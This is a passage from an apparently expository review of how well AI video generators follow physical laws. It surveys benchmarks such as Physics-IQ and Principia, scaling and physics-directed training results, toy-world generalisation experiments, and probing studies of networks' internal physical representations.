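Whether this counts as progress in video modelling depends on which argument it is meant to support. OpenAI argued in 2024 that object permanence and 3D consistency emerge as a video model grows. Genie 3's temple supports that argument to some degree. A kitchen fire that unfolds in the right order because a language model planned it does not support it, since language models could already describe how a fire develops. Google DeepMind argues that generated worlds can serve as training grounds for agents, which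 does not depend on where the coherence comes from. An agent that practises fighting a fire needs the sprinklers to come on at the right moment, whichever model keeps track of them.

The line between the two kinds of model was arguably never clear. Sora learned from captions that another model had written, and people also use what they know in words when they imagine a scene. AGI may well turn out to be a hybrid. But a forecaster who has already accounted for what Gemini can do as a language model should not count the same ability again because it now steers a video. The advance is in combining models, so that a language model can steer a generated world in real time and adjust when a user interferes.

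Google DeepMind could show how much Gemini and the video model each contribute by running the same scenes with the same user actions, with and without Gemini supervising. It could then count how often objects persist when the user leaves and returns, and how often events happen in the right order. The product page contains no such comparison. Gemini would probably make a large difference to the order of events and a small one to the shape of the tower. If so, most of the remaining drift would have to be fixed in the video model.

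## Whether generated video obeys physical laws

Video generators follow physical laws better than they did in 2024, but the best models still score only about 40 to 60 percent on the stricter tests. Some of these tests award points when a clip resembles film of a real experiment, and others when it satisfies an equation. One model's score doubled when researchers rewrote the prompts.

### Three ways to test a clip

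Researchers can ask judges whether a clip looks plausible, compare the clip with real footage of the same experiment, or measure the motion and check it against a physical law.

Plausibility ratings cover the widest range of scenes. *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 350 prompts on subjects such as driving, robotics and natural scenes. Human voters answered five yes-or-no questions about each clip: whether an object moved without a force, changed shape for no reason or passed through another object, whether a liquid flowed unnaturally, and whether anything defied gravity. When Li and colleagues converted the votes into comparisons between models, voters agreed on the winner 70 percent of the time.

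Every model scored at least 0.90 out of 1 on gravity. One version of CogVideoX, an open model from 2024, scored 0.96 on gravity but only 0.43 on keeping objects intact. People notice a melting car much more easily than a ball accelerating at 7 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. A clip in which nothing falls is also unlikely to fail the gravity question.

AI judges are cheaper than people, but they make errors. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) showed four AI models videos with correct physics and simulations that deliberately broke a physical law. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged 66 percent correctly. The other three scored between 50 and 55 percent, about the same as guessing. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) had another AI model rate 630 generated clips from 1 to 5. The model gave a 5 to a clip that collapsed into noise and a 1 to a clip of a clean,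 smooth fall.

Comparing a generated clip with film of a real experiment removes opinion from the scoring. But the film shows only one outcome, and sometimes several are possible. A pencil balanced on its tip can fall in any direction, and a model loses points if its pencil falls in a different direction from the one in the film. It also loses points if the camera moves or if the prompt left out something important, though neither is a mistake about physics.

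To test a law directly, software tracks an object from frame to frame, measures a quantity such as a pendulum's period, and compares it with the value the law predicts. This works only if the object stays recognisable, and it tests only the quantity measured. A generated video also has no known scale in metres, so many of these tests use ratios in which the scale cancels. But a ratio can be right even when the absolute values are wrong. For example, two balls can both fall too slowly and still have the correct ratio of falling times. Khanbayov and Kurban discuss an earlier study by Thozhiyoor's group in which objects in generated videos did fall too slowly, as if gravity were weaker than on Earth.

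### Comparing clips with film

The best-known comparison of generated video with real footage is Physics-IQ, which Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They ran 66 experiments, such as toppling a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, and filmed each one twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds and a written description, and generates the next five. Models that accept only a still image receive the last frame of the three seconds.

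Software then finds the pixels that change between frames in both the film and the generated clip, and measures how much the two sets overlap. One measure compares only where motion occurs, another compares where and when it occurs, and a third compares how much occurs at each place. A fourth compares the pixels' colours directly. Two runs of a real experiment never match exactly, so Motamed and colleagues would give the top score of 100 to a model whose clips matched the first run as closely as the second run did.

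The best of the eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that could take several frames as input, scored 29.5. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8, and Sora came last with 10.0. In one experiment, a burning match goes into a glass of water. Runway's model generated frames that each looked realistic but formed an impossible sequence, in which a candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire.

To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick out the generated one. It was right 55.6 percent of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing, and 86.9 percent of the time for a version of Google's Lumiere. Sora's clips were the most realistic by this measure, but Sora had the lowest physics score. Across all eight models, realism and physics scores had no statistically significant correlation.

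Sora's result shows that realism does not guarantee accurate physics. It is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only eight models a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Sora is also a film-making tool, and it often cut to a new shot even when the prompt asked for a fixed camera. This affected its score because a cut changes nearly every pixel. Motamed and colleagues expected the score to improve substantially if a future version kept the camera still. Sora also received only one frame, which cannot show how fast a ball is moving. VideoPoet's score fell from 29.5 to 20.3 when it received one frame instead of several.

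### Correcting the test

In June 2026, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues published an audit, *Physics-IQ Verified*, with two of the original authors as advisers. They found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck without giving the ball's speed or saying that it would hit the duck. A model that showed the ball stopping short lost points, even though this was a reasonable reading of the prompt. In 59 videos, the software had also picked up motion unrelated to the physical effect, such as a piece of apparatus turning.

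Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts, removed the stray motion and changed the formula. The original formula combined results across the whole set of videos, which gave some experiments more influence than others. The new one scores each video separately:

$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_1}{r_1}\right)+\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_2}{r_2}\right)+\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_3}{r_3}\right)+\min\!\left(1,\frac{r_4}{v_4}\right)\right]$$

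Here $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the three overlaps between the generated clip and the film, and $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the same overlaps between the two real runs. The last ratio is inverted because it compares pixel errors, where smaller is better.

Suppose the motion in a generated clip overlaps the motion in the real film by 0.35, while the motion in two real runs of the experiment overlaps by 0.70. The first ratio is 0.35/0.70, or 0.5. If the overlap in both place and time is 0.15 for the generated clip and 0.50 between the real runs, the second ratio is 0.3. If the overlap weighted by amount of motion is 0.24 for the clip and 0.60 between the real runs, the third is 0.4. The fourth ratio is inverted because lower pixel error is better, so an error of 0.005 for the clip and 0.002 between the real runs gives 0.002/0.005, or 0.4. The average of the four ratios is 0.40, which appears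 on the leaderboard as 40 points. This score does not mean that the model gets 40 percent of experiments right.

With the same numbers, the original formula averages the first three ratios and subtracts the extra pixel error, giving 0.40 − 0.003 = 0.397. The two scores are nearly the same, but the pixel error barely affects the original score and accounts for a quarter of the new one.

The corrections changed the order of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.46, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The open model Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and xAI's Grok Imagine Video took the lead with 34.8 points. The better prompts and cleaner recordings caused the reordering, since the new formula alone did not change the order. Better prompts alone raised Sora 2's score on the original formula from 12.7 to 25.3,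 largely because the camera moved less.

Sora 2's scores also fell over time. Rädsch and colleagues ran the original test on it in October 2025, soon after its release, and it scored 42.8. With the same prompts and formula, it scored 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. The October score comes from one run, but repeated runs in April differed by only about a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

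They do not explain the decline. The roughly eightfold rise in pixel error and the large benefit from better prompts both suggest that the camera had started to move or cut more often. OpenAI ran Sora 2 on its own servers and could have changed the model or its settings without changing the name. If so, the drop is weak evidence of how well Sora 2 represented falling objects. The drop also means that a score for such a model applies only to the date of the test.

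### Measuring motion against a law

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests eight models on 40 tasks without using filmed footage. The tasks cover subjects that include collisions, pendulums, light, melting ice, magnetism and surface tension. For each task, every model generated four clips from the same starting image and prompt, for a total of 1,280 videos.

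One task involves throwing a ball at 45 degrees. If the launch speed is $v$, the ball starts with a horizontal speed and a vertical speed of $v/\sqrt{2}$ each. Without air resistance, its greatest height $H$ and the distance $R$ at which it returns to its starting height are

$$H = \frac{(v/\sqrt{2})^2}{2g} = \frac{v^2}{4g}, \qquad R = \frac{v^2}{g}, \qquad \frac{H}{R} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Launch speed and gravity $g$ cancel in the ratio of the ball's peak height $H$ to the horizontal distance $R$ it travels, so software can measure $H$ and $R$ in pixels. A generated ball that rises 90 pixels and lands 300 pixels away has a ratio of 0.30, which is too high. Because $g$ cancels, the test would not detect a ball that flew in a perfect arc under the Moon's gravity. The best model on the projectile task, MiniMax H3, scored 39 out of 100.

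Most measurements earn partial credit equal to $1/(1+|e|/a)$, where $e$ is the error and $a$ sets how quickly the credit falls. In one task, two pendulums of different lengths swing side by side. If one is four times as long as the other, each of its swings should take twice as long. If each swing takes only 1.5 times as long in a generated clip, the error is $|1.5^2/4 - 1| = 0.44$. Gao and colleagues use $a = 0.20$, so the clip still earns 0.31 for that measurement. A total of 50 points can therefore include many clips in which the motion is clearly wrong.

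An AI model also scores each clip's consistency, meaning whether objects persist and the picture stays coherent. Consistency makes up 15 percent of the total and physics 85 percent, but a clip with a consistency score below 80 gets nothing for physics. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76 and MiniMax H3 second with 54.89. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super followed with 42.46, and CogVideoX1.5 came last with 18.81.

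Scores varied widely by task. Every model scored between 93 and 99 on communicating vessels, in which liquid settles at the same height in containers joined at the bottom. On free fall, the average was 26.61, even though every clip passed the consistency check. Passing that check is worth 12 to 15 points, so the average physics score was about 14 to 17 out of 100.

A single picture can show the correct answer for the vessels, and a model then only has to keep the liquid still. For free fall, the model has to put the ball in the right place in every frame. The ball should fall four times as far in two seconds as in one, so a steady descent is wrong even though it looks coherent. Gao and colleagues likewise suggest that stable arrangements may partly explain why some tasks were easier.

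The melting tasks show how a model could correctly keep a water level constant for the wrong reason. When floating ice melts, the water level stays the same. If a stone is frozen inside the ice, the level drops, because the stone displaces its weight in water while the ice keeps it afloat but only its volume once it sinks. Seedance 2.5 scored 95.61 with plain ice, while all eight models got zero for physics with the stone. A model that always kept the water level constant would produce the same pair of results as Seedance.

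The measuring software works well on simple material. When Gao and colleagues tested it on 480 animations computed from the correct equations, the animations scored an average of 97.5 points. But when the software ranked pairs of clips from the same task, its rankings matched a human annotator's on only 51.58 percent of them, while human annotators agreed with one another on 56.60 percent. People find these judgments difficult, so some of the disagreement may be human error. Generated clips are also messier than animations, and tracking mistakes probably lowered the models' scores somewhat.

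Gao and colleagues tested no video models from Google or OpenAI. Their results show what leading models from other developers could do in late 2026, but not whether Google DeepMind's claims about Veo 3 or OpenAI's claims about Sora 2 are true.

### Paired objects, requested values and chains of laws

*Principia* does include Google's models. Thozhiyoor and colleagues filmed pairs of objects whose motions must match in some way. For example, two blocks of different mass that start together on identical ramps should reach the bottom together. A clip of either block sliding alone can look perfectly natural, and the mistake appears only when both are in view. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are two quantities that should be equal, the score is

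$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}$$

If the blocks arrive after 20 and 30 frames, the score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8, even though one block took 50% longer than the other.

The larger Wan 2.2 model had the highest average score of the six models across eight kinds of motion, at 0.419. Gemini Omni, the video generator that helps keep Genie 4's worlds close to real behaviour, scored 0.409, and Veo 3.1 scored 0.379. All six scored about 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. Gemini Omni scored 0.852 on the sliding blocks but only 0.295 on falling balls.

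Every model scored below 0.08 on the momentum test, in which a ball rolls down a ramp and pushes a block. The score is the share of scenes in which the correct block travels farther, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The models probably failed in a more basic way, for instance by not moving the blocks at all. The overall averages therefore combine inaccurate motion with a lack of motion.

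Anyone training a robot for the Moon also needs to be able to choose the gravity. Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether three older open models would follow a prompt that described the desired gravity. They generated clips of a moving disk, tracked it, and calculated the gravity in each clip from the disk's motion. On simulator videos, the same software recovered the correct values almost exactly.

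None of the three models detectably followed the requested gravity. Each clip starts from random noise determined by a number called the seed. With one seed, CogVideoX showed a gravity of about 11.4 metres per second squared for every request between 5 and 15, and with another it showed about 7.1. Averaging over many seeds would have hidden this consistency by mixing the different values. LTX-Video mostly left the disk near where it started, even when the prompt described violent acceleration on Jupiter.

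Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. Their scenes contain plain shapes that look little like ordinary footage. In ten of the 18 combinations of model and task, no clip contained motion that the software could fit to a law, and only three gave results precise enough to rule out that the model had followed the request. Seedance 2.5 and Veo 3.1 may behave differently. The experiment is still worth repeating on them, because the plausibility ratings and most of the ratio tests would miss this kind of failure.

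Many real events involve several laws in sequence. A ball may roll down a ramp, fly off the end and hit another ball, so an error in its speed on the ramp affects both the flight and the collision. *Apple-π* (2026) has 400 cases in mechanics, some governed by one law and others by several. The first frame is labelled with quantities such as mass and speed. Separate tasks require a model to reproduce the labels, identify the law and generate the motion.

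Seedance 2.0 had the highest overall score of the five video models, at 0.473, but that figure includes credit for copying labels and writing formulas. It scored 0.315 for generating the full motion. Across all the tasks, it scored 0.389 on cases with several laws in sequence and between 0.450 and 0.510 on the groups with one law. Veo 3.1 scored 0.313 overall, 0.160 for full motion and 0.235 on cases with several laws. These cases were not harder for every model, since HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored lower on gravity alone.

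Two image generators, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, did better than any video model, with overall scores of about 0.70. They were much better at reading the labels and choosing the formula. They scored about 0.41 for the motion, but they had to produce only a few still frames rather than a whole video. Gemini 3 Flash, which recognised broken laws only 66 percent of the time in *Principia*, judged part of the work. The motion scores are more dependable than the overall ones because they also rely on measured positions and speeds.

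### Whether scores have risen

Progress has to be measured on a single test, because each test has its own tasks and scoring formula. The original Physics-IQ allows one fair comparison. In early 2025, the best model that worked from a single image was Runway Gen 3, which scored 22.8. With the same prompts and formula, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, and Wan 2.2 scored 35.4 in the 2026 audit.

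The highest score of any kind rose further, from 29.5 to 62.6. The later score comes from a method that uses V-JEPA 2 to guide a video generator and choose among its clips. V-JEPA 2 is a successor to the Meta model that predicts without generating images. Choosing the best of several attempts is useful, but it raises the score without improving the generator.

The table gives Physics-IQ Verified results for more models, combining figures from Rädsch and colleagues with those collected in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), a paper on physics-directed training. The models generated each clip from a single image.

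| Model | Year of release | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | 2024 | 31.8 |
| Wan 2.2, larger version | 2025 | 32.2 |
| Sora 2 | 2025 | 40.6 in October 2025 with the old prompts; 26.5 in April 2026 with the new ones |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 2025 | 33.4 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 2026 | 34.8 |
| MiniMax H3 | 2026 | 39.8 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, 16 billion parameters | 2026 | 37.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Super, 64 billion parameters | 2026 | 42.7 |

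The best score rose by about 11 points in two years, though not steadily. In April 2026, a small open model from 2024 scored almost as high as Wan 2.2 and higher than Sora 2. Even Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA advertised as first among open models, scores far below the maximum of 100.

The Last Exam suggests faster progress, since Seedance 2.5 scored three times as high as CogVideoX1.5, a model from late 2024. The two models also differ in size and resolution, so time alone does not explain the gap. Comparing generated video with film may also understate the difference between the models, because it gives some credit for a still camera and an unchanged background, which an older model can produce. Neither test covers any version of Genie, so no comparable score supports Google DeepMind's description of Genie 4's physics as advanced.

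Plausibility ratings leave almost no room to show improvement. Cosmos 3 Nano scored 4.50 out of 5 for physics on WorldModelBench, and an earlier version of the Chinese model Kling had already scored 4.81. But with ordinary prompts, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 30 out of 100 on Physics-IQ Verified.

### Model size and physics-directed training

OpenAI argued in 2024 that video models would become simulators of the physical world as they grew. Larger models score higher on physical consistency, but the gains are uneven. In *Principia*, by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, the score rose from 0.205 to 0.419 between the 5-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Wan 2.2, which also differ in design. The score for NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5 rose only from 0.148 to 0.199 between the 2-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions, and the larger version did worse on falling and bouncing balls. Both families improved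 on average, so the paper's claim that increasing a network's size does not improve its physical consistency is too strong.

In a more recent comparison, the version of Cosmos 3 with four times as many parameters scored 5.4 points higher on Physics-IQ Verified when given one starting image, and 1.6 points higher when given several frames. If every further quadrupling added 5.4 points, reaching 100 would take more than ten of them and a model about two million times larger. Progress is unlikely to follow that line, because training data and methods improve too, but the calculation shows that adding parameters alone is a slow way to make the physics accurate.

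Training aimed at physics improved one video generator about as much as quadrupling its size. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* describes a method that adds a set of slots to the generator's network. The slots hold a forecast of how the scene will develop, which comes from a separate predictive model of the V-JEPA type. During training, the network also learns to bring the contents of the slots closer to a description of what actually happens next in the video. This raised Cosmos 3 Nano's score from 37.3 to 43.6, slightly above that of the version four times its size, and added less than half a percent to its parameters.

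The extra training videos probably do not explain the gain. Training the smaller Wan 2.2 on the same videos without the slots hardly changed its score, while training it with the slots raised the score by 1.5 points. More general training in visual reasoning has also had a small effect. A version of Wan 2.2 trained on reasoning puzzles scored 37.8 on the Last Exam, compared with 35.7 for the original.

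Prompts and settings can matter as much as model size or training. Cosmos 3 Nano scored 30.2 with ordinary prompts and 37.3 when a language model rewrote them in NVIDIA's preferred format and the researchers changed some generation settings. In a separate experiment, Rädsch and colleagues gained only about one point by having a language model expand their improved prompts. The settings and the exact format may therefore account for much of the seven-point difference. If a new model scores five points higher than an old one, the only reason may be that its prompts were prepared more carefully.

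The slots also complicate the argument that physics emerges from scale, because Cosmos 3 Nano had come to rely heavily on a forecast from a second model. When the researchers replaced the forecast with zeros, Cosmos 3 Nano's score with ordinary prompts fell from 36.0 to 16.8, while Wan 2.2 lost only 2.6 points.

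## Whether the models learn laws or imitate examples

Video models appear to both learn laws and imitate examples. Small generators trained only on simulated balls imitate the nearest training example when a ball moves faster than any in their training data. Large pretrained generators, after further training on videos of a swinging lamp, follow the equation of a pendulum even for lamps that hang lower than any in those videos. But some of these large models leave the lamp frozen at an angle when given only one starting frame.

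When an object falls correctly in a benchmark clip, the model may be applying a rule or recalling examples from training. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that the text prompt may also be responsible. An apple may fall because the model represents the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt asked for a falling apple. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by controlling everything a model sees in training, examining its internal activations, and pushing on the objects in its videos.

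### Training on a world with known laws

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on clips from a two-dimensional physics simulator, so they knew every training example and the exact law behind it. The generators had the same basic design as Sora but continued a clip from its opening frames, without a caption.

The clips showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a thrown ball falling in an arc. The models received three frames, enough to show how fast each ball was moving, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. Kang and colleagues trained models with 22.5, 89.5 or 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. The balls in the training clips had speeds from 1 to 4 units and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The out-of-distribution tests changed the speed (below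 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6), the radius (below 0.6 or between 1.5 and 2), or both.

The error for a clip is the average difference between the generated and the correct velocity:

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v^i_t - \hat v^i_t\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of frames in which they are fully visible, $v^i_t$ is the velocity of ball $i$ measured from the generated pixels, and $\hat v^i_t$ is its velocity in the simulator. Measuring from pixels is slightly imprecise, so even the simulator's own clips have an error of about 0.010.

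Inside the training range, the models came close to that minimum. On the constant-speed task, the error was 0.022 for the smallest model with the smallest dataset and 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model with 3 million clips. Outside the range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. As the dataset grew, the middle-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. Results for collisions and arcs followed the same pattern.

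The training loss makes this result less surprising. Let $g(v)$ be the speed that a model gives a ball that enters at speed $v$. The law of inertia requires $g(v) = v$ for every speed, but training only penalises errors at speeds between 1 and 4. A function that equals $v$ up to 4 and then stays at 4 has the same training loss as the law. A physicist would choose the law because it is simpler, but nothing guarantees that the network will.

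The models were much better at filling gaps in the training data, as long as the gaps weren't too wide. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained only on very slow balls (1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4), and the speeds of balls in between drifted toward one group or the other. When they narrowed the gap or put back some of the missing speeds, the models handled most of the remaining cases correctly. In collisions, too, errors stayed small for combinations of speeds between the training examples and grew large beyond them.

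### Matching a new case to an old one

Kang and colleagues then looked at what the models did instead of applying the law. They trained one model on balls moving right at speeds from 2.5 to 4. When they gave it slower balls, the balls tended to speed up. They trained a second model on the same clips plus mirror images, so that it saw fast balls moving in both directions. With this model, some slow balls that had been moving right turned around. A slightly wrong rule for speed would not explain the reversal, but continuing from a similar-looking training clip would, because some of the closest clips showed a ball moving left.

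Kang and colleagues tested features in pairs to find out which counted most towards similarity. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 test cases, the model kept the colour and changed the shape, so a blue ball became a blue square and a red square became a red ball. Similar comparisons gave an order of priority: colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. For example, a slow ball in the colour of the fast training balls kept its colour and sped up.

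The order probably follows from the number of pixels that each change affects. Changing a ball from blue to red changes all of its pixels, while changing it into a square of similar size changes only the corners. A model trained to minimise squared error would therefore preserve colour rather than shape. Kang and colleagues tested this with a ring, which differs from a ball in many more pixels than a square does. The preference for colour disappeared, and a red ring sometimes turned into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring. They suggest that the low priority of shape may explain why larger video generators have trouble keeping objects intact.

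The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. In Kang and colleagues' test scenes, a red ball and four objects from a set of eight, such as bars, jars and other balls, fall and hit one another. The eight objects give 70 possible groups of four. The researchers trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of these groups, with 100,000 clips per group, and tested them on 10 groups the models had not seen. Ten people judged whether each generated clip obeyed physical laws. They rejected 67 percent of the clips from the model trained on 6 groups, 18 percent with 30 groups and 10 percent with 60. They rejected 24 percent of the clips from a smaller model trained on 60 groups.

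Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of training clips matters more than their number. The experiment does not fully separate the two, because the model trained on ten times as many groups also had ten times as many clips. But the results on familiar groups support their conclusion. The rejection rate for those groups was 3 percent with 6 groups and 2 percent with 60, so 600,000 clips were already enough to learn the 6 groups they covered.

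Some failures could be traced to a gap in the training data. In one test, the training clips showed balls colliding and balls bouncing off a wall, but none of the bouncing balls were red. In the generated videos, a red ball that collided near the wall sometimes vanished, perhaps because the most similar bouncing examples had no red ball.

### What the toy setting shows about large models

Kang and colleagues trained the models under nearly ideal conditions, with clean pictures, one law at a time and up to 3 million examples. The models still did not learn the law of inertia as a general rule. This is good evidence that lowering training loss is not enough by itself to make a model learn such a rule, and it counts against the simplest reading of OpenAI's 2024 argument, that scale alone turns a video generator into a simulator.

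The result from Kang and colleagues is much weaker evidence about what Veo or Seedance has learned. If a model has only seen balls moving at speeds from 1 to 4, little in its training would teach it that speed can take any value. Internet video shows cars, snails, bullets and falling leaves, so most speeds that a user asks for fall between speeds in the training data, and even the small models did well in that case. A large model may also have learned from one kind of object that motion continues, and apply this to another. Kang and colleagues could not test this because their models had seen only balls and squares.

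The researchers also trained one existing generator, Stable Video Diffusion, on the constant-speed clips. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, both higher than for their own model of 89.5 million parameters. Pretraining on internet video therefore did not solve the problem. But because Stable Video Diffusion did worse even on familiar speeds, it had probably adapted badly to plain coloured shapes, which makes its failure outside the range hard to interpret.

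Real scenes also have far more than 70 combinations of objects, and their appearance varies much more. In *Apple-π*, video models scored lower on filmed scenes than on simulated ones even though the laws were the same. Large models' training covers more of the world than that of Kang's models, which makes their task easier, but they also have more to cover, which makes it harder.

### Reading physical quantities inside a network

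A probe offers more direct evidence than a generated clip. The simplest probe is a linear formula, $\hat q = w\cdot h + b$, that estimates a quantity $q$, such as speed, from the activations $h$ in one layer of a network. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on some videos and test the formula on others. If its estimates are accurate on the test videos, that layer contains information about $q$ in an easily readable form.

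*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two networks that turn video into internal representations but do not generate it. It used pairs of simulated clips that were identical until an object in one did something impossible, such as vanishing or changing from a cube into a cone. In the early layers, probes could barely distinguish possible clips from impossible ones. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, their accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 percent. Probes could detect speed from the first layers, but direction of motion only at the depth where they could detect impossibility.

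For comparison, Joseph and colleagues probed for the number of objects in a scene and the kind of action shown. Neither showed the same jump, but detection of clips with shuffled frames did. The jump therefore seems to mark the point where the network combines information over time. When they suppressed attention between neighbouring patches at that depth, the probe's fit for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 (1 is perfect), and accuracy on impossible clips fell from 78 to 62 percent. Accuracy at classifying still images barely changed.

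A physics engine stores an object's direction once and uses it in every calculation that needs it. Joseph and colleagues found nothing like that in these networks. The activations that encode direction overlapped with those that encode impossibility no more than chance would predict. Direction was also spread over 40 to 50 dimensions, and changing any one of them had almost no effect on a probe's reading of direction. By changing all of them together, the researchers could set the reading to within half a degree of a target. They checked this with another probe reading because these networks do not generate video.

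Diffusion models are harder to probe because they normally start from noise rather than a real clip. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, solved this by running generation backward. They compressed a real or simulated clip, then reversed the model's denoising steps to recover the noise that would have produced it. At each of 100 steps, they recorded the activations and trained probes to separate possible clips from impossible ones.

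The study examined small versions of three open generators, Wan, LTX and CogVideoX. Probes trained to tell possible from impossible events were right half the time on the compressed video that the transformers receive as input, no better than guessing. On the activations inside Wan's transformer, probes averaged 81 percent, compared with 71 percent for a version of V-JEPA 2. The chance result on the input means that the transformer computes the distinction itself. Training a network to remove noise can therefore produce a representation of which events are possible, even though the loss does not explicitly require one.

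The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less reliable because Esmati and colleagues averaged over all layers, and Joseph and colleagues found that the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers perform close to chance. A network with one third of its layers at 50 percent and the rest at 85 percent would average about 73 percent, close to V-JEPA 2's score here. This calculation is rough because the datasets and methods differ, but the gap between the best layers of the two kinds of model may be much less than ten points.

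Impossible events, such as a cube turning into a cone, rarely appear in ordinary footage, so a model that detects only how surprising a clip is might produce the same probe results as one that represents solid objects. To separate these explanations, researchers would need clips that are strange but possible, such as a magic trick with a visible mechanism, and clips that look ordinary but break a physical law.

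Esmati and colleagues also trained probes on Kang's clips of thrown balls. The probes recovered the starting position almost perfectly in all three models. For starting speed, the fit was 0.88 in Wan and about 0.99 in the other two. So large generators represent a ball's speed in the kind of clip that Kang's models continued incorrectly. This doesn't show that the large generators would continue the clips correctly, because the speed is visible in the frames and a network can register it without applying the law of inertia.

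### Why a readable quantity may go unused

A probe can detect information that has no effect on what the model generates. Esmati and colleagues added noise to each layer of Wan in turn and measured how much less plausible the resulting clips became. Noise had the largest effect around the third to fifth of the 30 layers, although plausibility was easiest for the probes to read around the 22nd. They judged the clips' plausibility with their probes, so the result is not an independent measure of the clips' physics. They describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

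Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, studied this question in worlds simple enough to check every answer. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in the board game Othello or the next frame in Rayworld, where two discs drift across a flat space and an observer sees them as a single row of pixels. They edited the model's activations to flip the colour of a piece in Othello or move a disc in Rayworld, and checked whether the next prediction matched the changed world. Their edit index runs from −1, where the prediction still matches the original world, to +1, where it matches the edited one.

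In ordinary Othello, where a player captures enemy pieces by enclosing them, edits based on a probe scored +0.82, so the model was evidently using the board that the probe read. Brodjian and colleagues then removed the captures. Without them, a piece's colour depends only on its square, so the list of moves is enough to work out the whole board. The model did not need the colours in this version. Probes still read the board perfectly, but they did so just as well from an untrained network, and edits had no useful effect (−0.95).

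Rayworld is closer to video. A linear probe of the model scored 0.87 out of 1 at recovering the discs' positions and velocities, compared with 0.31 when it read the frames directly. But edits based on the probe scored −0.10 and hardly changed the next frame. A more flexible probe did almost as well on an untrained network as on the trained one, so even high accuracy was weak evidence of what training had added. Brodjian and colleagues suspect that the model never forms a map of where the discs are. It seems to shift the recent frames and then refine them into a picture of the next one.

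A second kind of edit, which used a network to translate a desired set of positions directly into activations, reached +0.59. A model may therefore be controllable even when a probe edit fails. But a successful edit does not prove that the model stores positions, since in Rayworld the translator seems to have worked by writing part of the next picture.

Their explanation uses a concept from the theory of prediction called the causal state, the least that a model must remember to predict as well as possible. Two histories $x$ and $x'$ belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same predictions for every future input $u$:

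$$P(o_{>t}\mid x,\, u_{>t}) = P(o_{>t}\mid x',\, u_{>t}) \quad \text{for all } u_{>t}$$

Here $o_{>t}$ stands for the future observations. If two arrangements of the world always lead to the same predictions, a model of any size can predict just as well without distinguishing them. But the model has to distinguish more arrangements when the user can do more. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by changing the viewpoint in Rayworld at every frame, so that the model had to form a state before it was given the observer's next position. In a version with eight pixels, the score for one probe-based edit rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

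This is a reason to expect more of Genie than of Sora. A Genie user can turn the camera at any moment, so the scene needs to make sense from every direction, which matters less for a fixed clip. But the networks in the experiment had only about 25 million parameters, and no published experiment has applied the same edits to Genie.

### Shaking the ceiling

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested whether large video models can respond correctly to a force. They simulated a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The movement of the ceiling goes in and the swing of the lamp should come out, with one correct answer for each earthquake:

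$$\ddot\theta = -\frac{g\sin\theta + \ddot u\cos\theta}{L} - 2\zeta\omega_n\dot\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the lamp, $u$ is the sideways position of the ceiling, $L$ is the effective length of the pendulum, and $\zeta$ is a small amount of damping. The natural frequency $\omega_n$ is given by $\omega_n^2 = g/L$, where $g$ is gravity. Dots mark rates of change.

Li and colleagues started with six pretrained video generators, including Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Cosmos 3 Nano. They froze the original weights and trained small added modules on 5,206 clips of lamps, using the ordinary video-generation loss with no physics term. Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing in 60 tests. Afterward, Wan's average error on 400 new cases was 18.7 millimetres, less than the width of a pixel.

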